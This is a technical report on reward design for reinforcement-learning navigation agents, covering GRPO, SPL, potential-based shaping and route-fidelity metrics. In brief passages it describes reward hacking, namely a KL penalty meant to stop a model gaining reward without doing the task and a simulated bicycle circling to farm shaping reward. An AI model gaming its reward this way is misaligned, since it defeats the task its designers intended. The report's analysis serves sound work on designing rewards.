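# Reinforcement learning for navigation from maps and images: rewards, constraints, failures and checks

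## The task, the map and the training signal

Reinforcement learning methods train an agent by scoring what it does. In navigation, the agent has to reach a goal or follow a described route using an image, either a map seen from above or the view from a camera at its own height. The score, called the reward, might depend on whether the agent arrived, how far it travelled, or how closely it kept to a route that people chose in advance. An agent can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, so the designer has to decide which one to reward.

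This description fits two kinds of system, one that writes a whole route onto a map image and one that moves through a building one step at a time. A result about one may not hold for the other.

### Writing a route and walking one

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. In *Ariadne*, Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025) trained one on mazes. Their model, the openly available Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, receives a picture of a maze with a green start cell, a red target cell and black walls. It writes out some reasoning and then a list of moves, each up, down, left or right. The model produces the whole route before anything checks it, so it gets no feedback along the way if a move runs into a wall.

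The text can also be a list of coordinates. *MapTrace* (Panagopoulou, Purohit and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a map of a mall, zoo or museum with a start and end point, and asks for an ordered series of points that joins them. It trains models on worked examples, without reinforcement learning, so its main contribution here is an exact definition of the task.

An embodied agent has a real or simulated body and sees the consequences of each step before it takes the next. *VLN-R1* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also starts from a VLM, but its model receives first-person video from Habitat, Meta's simulator, loaded with scans of real buildings. The model also receives a written instruction, such as "go past the kitchen table, take the hallway on the left and stop at the bedroom." It answers with four commands: forward, turn left, turn right and stop. This task is called vision-and-language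 navigation (VLN). The agent succeeds if it gives the stop command within a set distance of the target, and fails if it reaches the target but keeps going.

*Beyond the Nav-Graph* (2020) moved VLN into continuous space, where each forward command moves the agent 0.25 metres and each turn rotates it 15 degrees. The agent sees through images of 256 by 256 pixels. In the older form of the task, it moved between fixed viewpoints 2.25 metres apart on average, and a single move could take it around a piece of furniture without extra actions. Step sizes still vary, and the RxR-Habitat challenge, as *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) describes it, uses turns of 30 degrees. Action counts from different benchmarks are therefore hard to compare.

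In some recent work, the model outputs both points on a map and movement commands. In one prompt from *GN0* (2026), the model receives an overhead map of the scene and a second image that marks the passable ground in white. It then has to output 13 points on the map, 0.25 metres apart, together with the six movement commands that match them.

### States, observations and returns

Like the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), this report uses the standard distinction between state and observation. The state is the full situation at one moment, including where the agent stands, which way it faces and where the walls are. The observation is the part of the state that the agent receives, which in a maze may be only what lies straight ahead. A picture of a door could come from many places in a building, each requiring a different move, so an embodied agent needs some memory of what it has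 already seen. A VLM given the complete map has less of this problem, though it still has to read the map correctly.

An action is whatever the agent can choose at a step. For the walker, that is a turn, a step forward or a stop. For a VLM, it is strictly speaking the next token, a small unit of text. The policy is the trained rule that turns what the agent sees into its next action or its written route. An episode is one attempt, from the start until something ends it, such as the stop command.

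The return adds up the rewards from a given moment onwards, usually with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 at the outset if it comes at the end of 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes at the end of 17, so maximizing return slightly favors reaching the reward sooner. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Whether that is the policy the designers wanted depends on the rewards.

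### A mask, three conditions and a small map

A program that checks routes needs to know where the ground is passable. It usually gets this from a traversability mask, a grid the size of the map with a 1 for every passable pixel or cell and a 0 for every blocked one. Given such a mask, Panagopoulou and colleagues count a path as valid if it runs continuously from the start to the end, every point in it lies on a passable pixel, and it does not cross an obstacle or leave the navigable area.

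The last two conditions differ when a route consists of a few widely spaced points, because two points can both be on open ground while the line between them runs through a wall. A route that meets all three conditions is map-valid. Similarly, a route on a subway map may use only the links that exist.

An invented map, small enough to check by eye, shows how this works. It has five columns and four rows, and y increases downwards, as in image files.

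| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **y = 0** | start | building | building | building | goal |
| **y = 1** | open | open | open | open | open |
| **y = 2** | open | hedge | hedge | hedge | open |
| **y = 3** | open | open | open | open | open |

The agent moves one cell at a time, up, down, left or right. Route A goes down to row 1, along it, and up to the goal, which takes 6 moves. Route B goes down to row 3 and along the far side of the hedge, which takes 10. Both are map-valid. The straight line along row 0 would take 4 moves, but it crosses 3 blocked cells. If that line is written as just two points, (0,0) and (4,0), it passes the test on points because both are open cells, and fails only on the segment between them.

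The geodesic distance from start to goal, the length of the shortest passable route, is 6, while the straight-line distance is 4. VLMs tend to draw the straight line even when it is blocked. *Teaching AI to read a map* (Panagopoulou and Goyal, 2026) describes models that may draw a route through an animal enclosure or a gift shop, and attributes this to training data that rarely shows that paths connect and walls block movement.

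An embodied agent needs many more decisions than the VLM to follow the same route. Suppose each cell is a metre wide and the agent starts out facing the goal, with steps of 0.25 metres and turns of 15 degrees. Route A then takes 24 forward commands, 18 turn commands for its three right-angled corners, and one stop. That is 43 decisions, compared with the 6 moves the VLM writes.

### Answers, demonstrations and scores

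Supervised fine-tuning needs a stored correct answer for every example, and it trains an existing model to give each token of that answer a higher probability. If the stored answer for the small map is route A, the model learns to write route A. It doesn't learn that route B is allowed and the line through the building is not, because training treats both as text other than the stored answer.

Imitation learning needs demonstrations that pair what the agent would have seen at each step with what an expert did there. The expert may be a person or a planning program with access to the full map. When a model writes its actions as text, imitation learning is the same procedure as supervised fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues begin this way, using 1.8 million samples in which the target is the expert's next six actions. But demonstrations cover only the places the expert went, so an agent that drifts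 off the route has no example for where it ends up. The DAgger procedure addresses this by letting the agent move for itself and asking the expert for the right action wherever it goes.

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score the agent's own attempts. The agent learns from those scores, so in principle it can find a good route that nobody demonstrated. *ETP-R1* (2025) trains one agent in three stages. The agent first learns to predict the next action on recorded routes, then trains with DAgger, and finally navigates whole episodes and receives a reward based on the result of each one. *Embodied-Navigator* (2026) also puts a brief supervised stage before reinforcement learning, to give the model a reasonable starting point.

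Calling a method "reinforcement learning" doesn't specify what the agent learns from. In the second stage of VLN-R1, the model writes six actions and earns a reward for each one that matches the expert's action at the same position, with earlier positions counting for more. There is no separate reward for arriving. A simplified version of this reward can be applied to the small map, with route A as the expert and every position counting equally. Route A is down, right, right, right, right, up. The first six moves of route B match it in three positions, and so do the four moves of the straight line through the building, so the allowed detour and the forbidden shortcut earn the same reward. This is still reinforcement learning, but the reward contains no more information about the map than the demonstration does.

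### Group relative policy optimization

Ariadne, VLN-R1, ETP-R1 and Embodied-Navigator all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect, and compares each attempt's reward with that prediction. For a language model, the critic is typically about as large as the policy, so it adds substantial memory and computation. GRPO drops the critic and compares each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same prompt.

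It begins by sampling a group of G answers to one prompt from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question, while Shen and colleagues and Qi and colleagues both used 8. A scorer then gives each answer a reward r. From each reward the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, m, and divides by the group's standard deviation, s. The result is the answer's advantage, A:

$$A = \frac{r - m}{s}$$

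Take the small map and a group of four answers. One is route A. Two are the straight line through the building. The last goes down to row 1, runs along it to (2,1) and ends there. The scorer pays 1 for a map-valid route that reaches the goal and 0 for anything else, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0 and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for route A and 0.0625 for each of the others, 0.75 in all. Dividing by four, the convention that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells out, gives 0.1875, whose square root is 0.433. Route A gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each of the others gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. (Code that divides by three instead would give +1.5 and −0.5.)

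The unfinished route gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the lines through the building. Every token in an answer carries that answer's advantage, so the update makes the route's three correct moves less likely too. Only route A, which starts the same way, makes those moves more likely.

With rewards of 0 and 1, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges advantages most when a group nearly always fails or nearly always succeeds. If a share p of the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of √((1−p)/p), which is 1 when half the group succeeds, 1.73 for one success in four and 2.65 for one in eight. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, treats it as a bias that such prompts produce larger advantages than evenly split ones. If all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the prompt gives no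 direction for improvement. The standard deviation is also zero in that case, and the small stabilizing constant in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) can prevent division by zero.

Next comes the update. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the policy now in training, divided by its probability under the policy that produced the sample. Let ρ_c be the same ratio held within the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, a step known as clipping. If A is the advantage of the answer to which the token belongs, the token contributes

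$$\min(\rho A,\ \rho_c A) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

GRPO averages this over the tokens of each answer, then over the answers in the group and over prompts, and adjusts the policy to raise the average. The clip limits how much one batch of samples can change the policy. With ε = 0.2, the value in Ariadne, raising the probability of a token in route A by more than 20 percent adds nothing further to the average, and neither does lowering the probability of a token in a failed answer by more than 20 percent. The clip has an effect only when the algorithm takes several update steps on the same samples. *DeepSeekMath* took only one, when every ρ is still exactly 1, so the clip had no effect there.

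The last term penalizes drift from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. D_KL measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty (0.04 in both DeepSeekMath and VLN-R1). Qi and colleagues say the term helps to avoid reward hacking, in which a model gains reward without doing the intended task. It is a blunt safeguard because it penalizes useful departures from the old behaviour as much as bad ones. Some later work, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), leaves the term out.

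Published versions of the formula need checking. Shen and colleagues' printed objective omits both the drift penalty and the advantage. Without the advantage, their rewards would have no effect on training, so its omission is almost certainly an error in the write-up. Qi and colleagues print the reference model in the denominator of ρ, where DeepSeekMath has the policy that produced the samples.

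For an embodied agent, the group can consist of whole walks. *Nipping the Drift in the Bud* (2026) samples several walks for one instruction. One takes the policy's preferred action at every step, and the others include some randomness. Each walk gets a single return that favours short successful paths. On the embodied version of route A, that one return would have to score all 43 decisions. For this reason, *Revisiting Topological Graphs for Macro Action based Closed-loop Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes back to PPO, which needs a critic but gives a separate estimate at each step. *Embodied-Navigator* stays with GRPO and adds rewards at every step, including rewards for getting closer to the target and for avoiding collisions.

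## Rewards for reaching the goal

The simplest reward for a navigation agent is 1 for arriving and 0 for anything else. If d_T is the geodesic distance left to the goal when the agent stops, and ε is the distance that counts as close enough, then

$$R_{\text{success}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the agent stops with } d_T < \varepsilon \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

VLN benchmarks usually set ε at 3 metres. This reward doesn't depend on the route taken, so routes A and B on the small map both earn 1. An agent that stops just short of the goal earns the same as one that never moves, and if every attempt in a group fails, there are no differences in reward for GRPO to use. *ActiveVLN* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) samples a group again if it contains no success, with at most two attempts. It also cuts off any walk that grows to more than twice the length of the expert's and counts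 it as a failure, which adds a length limit to the reward.

A progress reward pays at every step for getting closer:

$$r_t = d_{t-1} - d_t$$

Rewarding the agent at each step for the reduction in its distance to the goal is a kind of reward shaping, and it gives the agent feedback before it has ever reached the goal. Over a whole episode, the rewards add up to d_0 − d_T, the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. This sum does not depend on the length of the route, and it includes no bonus for arriving, because the last metre earns the same reward as any other.

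A step cost takes the length into account. If T is the number of moves and c the price of each, the reward is

$$R = R_{\text{success}} - cT$$

This favours route A over route B, but a VLN agent can stop anywhere, so it can avoid the penalty by stopping at once. If the penalty c is 0.05 per move and an untrained agent has a one-in-five chance of reaching the goal in 6 moves, trying has an expected return of 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, while stopping at once returns 0. Early in training, when success is rare, the agent may learn to stop immediately.

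SPL, success weighted by path length, avoids that problem by giving every failure the same score. With L* for the shortest length and L for the length travelled,

$$\text{SPL} = R_{\text{success}} \cdot \frac{L^*}{\max(L, L^*)}$$

Here is how the four rewards score some attempts on the small map, if success means stopping on the goal cell itself.

| Attempt | Success | Progress | Success with step cost | SPL |
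|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A, 6 moves | 1 | 6 | 0.70 | 1 |
| Route B, 10 moves | 1 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
| Stops at (2,1) after 3 moves | 0 | 3 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Stops at once | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the progress reward gives credit to an attempt that gets halfway. SPL also ignores turning, so an embodied agent isn't penalized for spinning on the spot before it sets off, whereas a step cost penalizes every turn. None of the four measures whether the agent followed its instructions on the way.

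### When extra rewards leave the best policy alone

Adding rewards for progress can change which policy is best. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that loses 1 for every move and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then gains 2 and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle can gain 1 per round trip, without limit, and collects more reward by never reaching the goal. Klassen quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards the goal without penalizing it for driving away. The bicycle drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

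Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Their setting is a Markov decision process. It has a finite set of states, and the chance of reaching each next state depends only on the current state and the action. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number, the potential, to every state. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is potential-based if it has the form

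$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

By the theorem, adding such an F to the original reward does not change the set of optimal policies. Adding an extra reward of any other form makes a worse policy optimal in some tasks, so judging whether it is safe requires knowing more about the task.

With a discount of 1, there must also be an end state that the agent cannot leave and that yields no more reward, every policy must eventually reach that state, and the potential there must be 0.

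The discount-1 case is easy to verify. Over a walk through states s_0, s_1, …, s_T, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots + [\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_{T-1})] = \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every state in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. A round trip ends where it began, so it earns no extra reward. In the bicycle example, if the potential rose by 3 per move forward, the agent would gain 3 for each move forward and lose 3 for each move back. A complete episode finishes in the end state, where the potential is 0, so its extra rewards total −Φ(s_0) whatever the route. Every policy's return from a given start therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. This holds however the agent picks its actions, so it also applies to an agent that sees only camera images.

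If the potential is minus the geodesic distance, F is the progress reward above. The theorem requires the potential to be 0 once the agent has stopped, wherever it stopped, so the stop command would have to add a reward equal to the remaining distance d_T. All four attempts in the table would then have a progress total of 6. Practical progress rewards leave out this final term, so an agent that stops halfway receives less than one that arrives. Designers usually want this, but the theorem's guarantee no longer applies.

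In GRPO, all walks in a group start from the same place, so shaping that satisfies the theorem adds the same constant to every walk's total reward, and subtracting the group's mean removes it. Such shaping can help an algorithm that assigns credit step by step, but it doesn't help one that scores only the whole walk.

### A potential that points the wrong way

The theorem allows any potential at all, including a bad one. On the small map, the first correct move takes the agent down to row 1. Its geodesic distance to the goal falls from 6 to 5, but its straight-line distance rises from 4 to about 4.12. The whole of route A, with a discount of 1, looks like this:

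| Cell reached | Straight-line distance | Shaping reward | Geodesic distance | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0), start | 4.00 | | 6 | |
| (0,1) | 4.12 | −0.12 | 5 | +1 |
| (1,1) | 3.16 | +0.96 | 4 | +1 |
| (2,1) | 2.24 | +0.93 | 3 | +1 |
| (3,1) | 1.41 | +0.82 | 2 | +1 |
| (4,1) | 1.00 | +0.41 | 1 | +1 |
| (4,0), goal | 0.00 | +1.00 | 0 | +1 |

The straight-line rewards total 4 for this route and for any other that reaches the goal, so they don't lead an agent that has learned the totals to prefer a worse route. They can still mislead an agent early in training, before it has learned those totals. If walking into the building leaves the agent where it is, that move earns a shaping reward of 0, while the only useful move earns −0.12. An agent that chooses moves by their immediate reward will keep walking into the wall until random exploration takes it past the corner.

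Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why the damage is temporary. A Q-value is the return an agent expects after taking a given action in a given state, and some algorithms learn by correcting a table of these estimates. Wiewiora proves that a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping whose estimates start at the potential. A straight-line potential is therefore a poor first guess that experience corrects, though the correction could take a very long time in a large building.

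The best first guess would be each state's true value under the optimal policy. With a reward of −1 per move and no discount, this is minus the geodesic distance to the goal. Each move along a shortest route then earns −1 + 1 = 0 and each move away from the goal earns −1 − 1 = −2, so the agent can choose correctly from the next reward alone. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) objects that this is circular, because computing the optimal values requires solving the task first. The objection has less force in navigation, because a planning program with the traversability mask can compute geodesic distances during training and the agent does not need them afterwards.

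Some recent work uses rewards that lack the guarantee of potential-based shaping. *SeeNav-Agent* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a step a reward of 1 if it brings the agent closer to the target or brings the target back into view, and 0 otherwise, and deducts 0.1 for actions that the agent cannot carry out. No potential produces this reward, because stepping away from the target and back earns a total of 1 instead of 0. Turning away and back can also earn 1.

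Their algorithm limits the problem by comparing each step's reward with the mean, m, of a group of 16 steps drawn at random from the whole batch, instead of adding these rewards up over the episode. Before scaling, the two steps of a there-and-back loop score −m and 1 − m, for a total of 1 − 2m, so a loop gains only while fewer than half of the steps in the group earn the reward. On a benchmark of short tasks within one room, the success rate was 72.3 percent with this method and 40.8 percent with GRPO trained on success alone, and both models saw the same annotated images. A reward that breaks the theorem's condition can therefore still work well, although the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

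### SimpleVLN

*SimpleVLN* (Hong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence so far for rewarding only success. The researchers train ready-made VLMs for VLN without changing their architecture. At each decision, the model receives the instruction, the current camera view and up to eight frames spread over the earlier part of the walk, but not its own past commands. It then writes a short series of commands.

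Training has three stages:

1. **Imitation.** The model learns to reproduce the expert's commands on recorded routes from two standard benchmarks, Room-to-Room (R2R) and Room-across-Room (RxR).
2. **Correction.** The researchers let the trained model walk for itself and compare its route with the reference route. If the two differ a lot, the expert's route goes into the training data, and otherwise the model's own route does. This is a variant of DAgger. The model then trains further on these routes, the original demonstrations and a third collection, ScaleVLN.
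3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model walks through new tasks in the training buildings and receives 1 for stopping within 3 metres of the goal and 0 otherwise. Another VLM writes the instructions for these tasks from a reference path, but the reward makes no use of that path.

Before reinforcement learning, adding the corrected routes to all the demonstrations raised the SR of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 57.9 to 65.4 on R2R-CE, the version of R2R with continuous movement, and from 55.3 to 63.4 on RxR-CE. Reinforcement learning then improved every model for which Hong and colleagues report scores before and after it. The tests used buildings that the models had not seen in training.

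| Model | R2R-CE SR | R2R-CE SPL | RxR-CE SR | RxR-CE SPL | RxR-CE nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 65.4 → 73.8 | 58.8 → 66.7 | 63.4 → 75.1 | 54.1 → 65.3 | 66.5 → 71.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 64.2 → 74.4 | 57.0 → 69.5 | 64.2 → 76.4 | 54.3 → 66.4 | 66.2 → 77.4 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 67.1 → 76.3 | 59.2 → 72.3 | 65.6 → 79.2 | 55.3 → 69.7 | 67.8 → 80.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 69.2 → 76.7 | 61.2 → 72.6 | 64.0 → 80.1 | 54.2 → 69.9 | 67.0 → 79.8 |

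SPL and nDTW, which measures similarity to the reference route, both rose although the reward included neither. This makes sense if most failed walks are long and leave the route, because turning them into successes improves SPL and nDTW as well as the success rate.

It is less clear how much of the gain comes from reinforcement learning, because the third stage also introduces new tasks and instructions, and no run trains on the same tasks by imitation. The choice of tasks does matter. In a smaller experiment, training on tasks from the R2R buildings alone brought RxR-CE SR to 65.8, while a mixture from all three collections brought it to 71.0.

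In earlier work, Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning raised SR by 11.6 points when the model saw both its past images and its past actions, but by only 0.6 points when it saw the images without the actions. Hong and colleagues also leave out past actions but still gain about 8 points, so the missing actions alone can't explain the earlier model's small gain.

### Rewarding SPL did not maximize SPL

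SPL seems a natural choice of reward if it is one of the scores that matter. Hong and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-VL 4B with GRPO, with a batch size of 32 and eight walks per instruction. Oracle success is the share of episodes in which the agent comes within 3 metres of the goal, whether or not it stops there.

| Training | R2R-CE oracle success | R2R-CE SR | R2R-CE SPL | RxR-CE SR | RxR-CE SPL |
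|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.3 | 65.4 | 58.8 | 63.4 | 54.1 |
| GRPO, SPL reward | 73.9 | 68.9 | 63.1 | 67.7 | 58.3 |
| GRPO, success reward | 73.1 | 70.1 | 65.6 | 71.0 | 62.1 |
| DAPO, success reward | 76.6 | 71.5 | 65.3 | 73.7 | 64.0 |

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, improved SR further but did not improve SPL on R2R-CE. The main results in the earlier table also use DAPO, with a batch of 256 and 16 walks per instruction, so those figures are higher still.

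In the two GRPO rows, the model trained on SPL surprisingly had a lower SPL than the model trained on success alone, by 2.5 points on R2R-CE and 3.8 on RxR-CE.

The agent trained on the SPL reward succeeded less often than the one trained on the success reward and also took less direct routes when it did succeed, so it was not sacrificing successes for shorter routes. Dividing SPL by SR gives the average path efficiency of the successful walks. On R2R-CE, this was 0.916 with the SPL reward and 0.936 with the success reward. On RxR-CE, it was 0.861 and 0.875, respectively.

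The formula is another possible cause, though the results count against it. As the paper describes it, the SPL reward divides the reference length by the travelled length, with no max in the denominator. If the code did the same, a walk that covered 7 metres of a 10-metre route and stopped at the edge of the 3-metre circle would earn 1.43 instead of 1, and the agent would have a reason to stop early. An agent that often stopped too early should have come within range of the goal less often, but the agent trained on SPL had slightly higher oracle success than the one trained on success. On R2R-CE, the difference comes from where the agents stopped after they had been near the goal.

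GRPO's advantage calculation offers a better explanation. Take a group on the small map with two copies of route A, one of route B and one failure. Under the success reward, route B gets an advantage of +0.58, like the other successes. Under the SPL reward, the scores are 1, 1, 0.6 and 0, with a mean of 0.65, so route B gets −0.12. Training then makes route B less likely because it is long, even though it reaches the goal. In a building, many of these long routes will be ones where the agent recovered from a mistake, a skill it needs.

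Dividing by the standard deviation can make this worse. Suppose all four walks succeed, three with an SPL of 1 and one with 0.9. The slightly longer walk gets an advantage of −1.73, the same as a single failure among three successes would get under the success reward. Four successes would produce no update under the success reward.

This account fits the results, but Hong and colleagues did not test it. They would need a run without the division, or a count of how often each agent recovers from a wrong turn. The difference could also be noise, at least on R2R-CE. Wang and colleagues report that its test set has 1,839 episodes, so the gap of 1.2 points in SR is about 22 episodes, and Hong and colleagues give only one figure for each reward. The gap on RxR-CE is larger and in the same direction, which makes pure chance less likely. Their paper supports only the narrower claim that the plain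 success reward worked better for one model and one training set-up.

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite for a different kind of graded reward. Rewarding success according to how close to the goal the agent stopped gave an SR of 48.1, compared with 46.2 for a flat reward of 15. Their printed formula multiplies the reward by d_T/3, which would give the most at the edge of the circle and nothing at the goal itself. But they attribute the result to the reward encouraging the agent to keep approaching the goal, so the formula is probably a misprint. Unlike grading by path length, grading by closeness doesn't penalize an agent for recovering from a mistake.

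### Rewards with several parts

Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Diversity-Driven Robust Vision-and-Language Navigation*, combine closeness and length. Their method, NavGRPO, trains agents that move between fixed viewpoints, and gives each walk the reward

$$R = e^{-d_T^2 / 2\varepsilon^2} \cdot R_{\text{success}} - 0.25 \cdot \frac{\max(L - L^*, 0)}{L^*}$$

Before any deduction for length, a stop exactly at the goal earns 1, a stop at the edge of the 3-metre circle earns about 0.61, and a stop just outside it earns 0. The deduction for length is mild, lowering route B's reward by 0.17 to 0.83, where SPL would give it 0.6. In the group of two copies of route A, one of route B and one agent that stops immediately, route B now scores above the mean, so training makes it more likely.

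Li and colleagues also leave out the division by the standard deviation, because it amplifies noise in groups whose walks are all alike. If the SPL reward failed in SimpleVLN for the reason suggested above, this design should reduce the problem.

But the deduction also applies to failed walks. When every walk in a group fails, those that wandered least score highest, and an agent that stops immediately scores 0, the most a failed walk can score. Li and colleagues store the instructions for which every walk failed and later train the agent on the expert's routes for them, which probably keeps it from learning to stop immediately.

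Their method also uses progress, but as a weight on each step's advantage. If A is the advantage of the whole walk, the weight is

$$1 + \text{sign}(A) \cdot \frac{d_{t-1} - d_t}{L^*}$$

Steps towards the goal get a larger share of the credit in a successful walk and a smaller share of the blame in a failed one. The paper describes these steps as always having the stronger effect, but this is true of its formula only when A is positive. On the small map, each of the three correct moves in the attempt that stops at (2,1) receives five sixths of the penalty that plain GRPO would give it, so the adjustment is in the right direction but small.

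On R2R with fixed viewpoints, NavGRPO raised the SR of the ScaleVLN model it builds on from 79.4 to 81.9 and the SPL from 70.0 to 72.7, averaged over three runs. Both the reward and the extra training on expert routes contributed to these results.

*ETP-R1* adds three terms together for R2R-CE:

$$R = [d_T < 1.5] + \text{SPL} - \frac{d_T}{6}$$

The bracket is 1 if the agent stops within 1.5 metres of the goal and 0 if not, which is stricter than the usual 3 metres. Assuming the SPL term keeps the usual limit, an agent that takes the shortest route receives 1.83 if it stops 1 metre from the goal and 0.67 if it stops 2 metres away. An agent that fails receives −0.67 if it stops 4 metres away and −1.67 if it stops 10 metres away. The last term is equivalent to the progress reward because every walk in a group has the same d_0, so rewarding d_0 − d_T and penalizing d_T produce identical advantages.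 This term has more effect here than shaping that satisfies the theorem could have, because it lacks the final adjustment that would cancel it.

This reward raised SR from 63 to 65 and SPL from 54 to 56, smaller gains than SimpleVLN's. The comparison is weak evidence about the rewards, because the model has only 0.5 billion parameters and the reinforcement stage used a tenth of the training episodes. *ETP-R1* varies several training settings but never removes a term from the reward, so we can't tell which of the three terms helped.

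The same agent needs a different reward for RxR-CE. Reference routes in R2R-CE are always the shortest, but those in RxR-CE are often deliberately longer, and the instructions describe those longer routes. SPL would reward the agent for ignoring the instructions and taking a shortcut. *ETP-R1* therefore replaces the shortest length in SPL with the length of the reference route, and adds terms that reward staying close to that route.

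## Rewards for following the prescribed route

*ETP-R1* needs a second reward for RxR-CE because an agent can reach the goal without following the directions. Suppose the directions for the small map describe route B, which goes down to the bottom row, along the far side of the hedge and up to the goal. An agent that follows them gets an SPL of 0.6, while one that ignores them and takes route A gets 1.0.

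The person who gave the directions may have chosen the route for a reason. Jain, Magalhaes and colleagues (2019), in *Stay on the Path*, point out that a robot that leaves the described route may enter places where it is unwanted or in danger.

### Why shortest-path benchmarks hide the conflict

Each reference route in R2R is the shortest path between a start and a goal in a scanned building, and comes with three written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions can therefore score an SPL of 1, but so can an agent that guesses the goal from the last sentence and goes straight there, usually along the same corridor. If every reference route on the small map were like route A, SPL would never penalize an agent for following the instructions, and the results would not show that it can do so on other routes.

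*Rethinking the Spatial Route Prior in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2021) calls this regularity the shortest-path prior. Its method drops the assumption for data in which the reference route can be a detour. Such data also require a score that compares the whole walk with the whole reference route, and researchers proposed two such scores in 2019.

### Coverage weighted by length score

Jain and colleagues' measure, coverage weighted by length score (CLS), has two factors. The first, path coverage, measures how near the agent's route P came to each point r of the reference route R:

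$$\text{PC} = \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} e^{-d(r,P)/\varepsilon}$$

|R| is the number of reference points, d(r, P) is the shortest passable distance from r to the nearest point of P, and ε is again the distance that counts as close enough to the goal. A reference point the agent visits contributes 1, and a point it misses by ε contributes 0.37.

The second factor compares the length of the agent's route, PL(P), with the length one would expect for that much coverage, which is EPL = PC · PL(R):

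$$\text{CLS} = \text{PC} \cdot \frac{\text{EPL}}{\text{EPL} + |\text{EPL} - \text{PL}(P)|}$$

In this example, route B is the reference, route A is the agent's walk and ε is one cell. Route A passes through four of route B's eleven points, and the point of route B farthest from route A is four moves away. Coverage is 0.47, so the expected length is 4.7 moves. The agent took 6, which gives a length factor of 0.78 and a CLS of 0.36.

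CLS ignores the order in which an agent visits the points on a route. If the directions are to walk clockwise around a hedge and return to the start, an agent that walks counterclockwise visits the same cells over the same distance and gets a perfect CLS of 1. Jain and colleagues limit their claim of a unique best route to reference paths that never revisit a point.

### nDTW

Ilharco, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *General Evaluation for Instruction Conditioned Navigation using Dynamic Time Warping*, fixed the problem with order. Dynamic time warping pairs up the points of two routes. The first points form a pair, and so do the last points. In between, the pairing can advance along either route or both, but it can never go back. Each pair costs the distance between its two points, and DTW(R, Q) is the total for the cheapest pairing of the reference R with the agent's route Q. The score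 is

$$\text{nDTW} = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{DTW}(R,Q)}{|R| \cdot \varepsilon}\right)$$

Identical routes score 1, and the score falls towards 0 as they diverge. The counterclockwise walk around the hedge has a cost of 36 over 15 reference points and scores 0.09. (Panagopoulou and colleagues use a related cost as an error for traced maps, where lower is better.)

The next table scores four attempts against route B, again with ε equal to one cell for CLS and nDTW.

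| Attempt | SPL | CLS | nDTW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route B, 10 moves | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Route B with one wrong step to (1,1) and back, 12 moves | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Route A, 6 moves | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Route B as far as (4,3), then stop | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Both newer measures penalize an agent only slightly for making a mistake and recovering, while SPL scores that agent below the one that never followed the directions. But the newer measures also score an agent that stops 3 cells short of the goal above one that arrives by the wrong route. For this reason, Ilharco and colleagues also defined SDTW, which equals nDTW for a successful walk and 0 for a failed one. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) still lists nDTW and SDTW among its measures.

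An equally good route loses more nDTW the farther it runs from the reference. If ε is 3 metres and the agent walks a metre to one side of the reference the whole way, the score is about exp(−1/3) = 0.72. The score also depends on the density of the points unless both routes have similar spacing, although Ilharco and colleagues describe nDTW as insensitive to density. This is because every point of the agent's walk must appear in some pair, but the formula divides only by the number of reference points. If the reference has a point every metre and the agent's walk has one every 0.25 metres, the same parallel walk scores about 0.26, so scores from papers that sample routes differently are not comparable.

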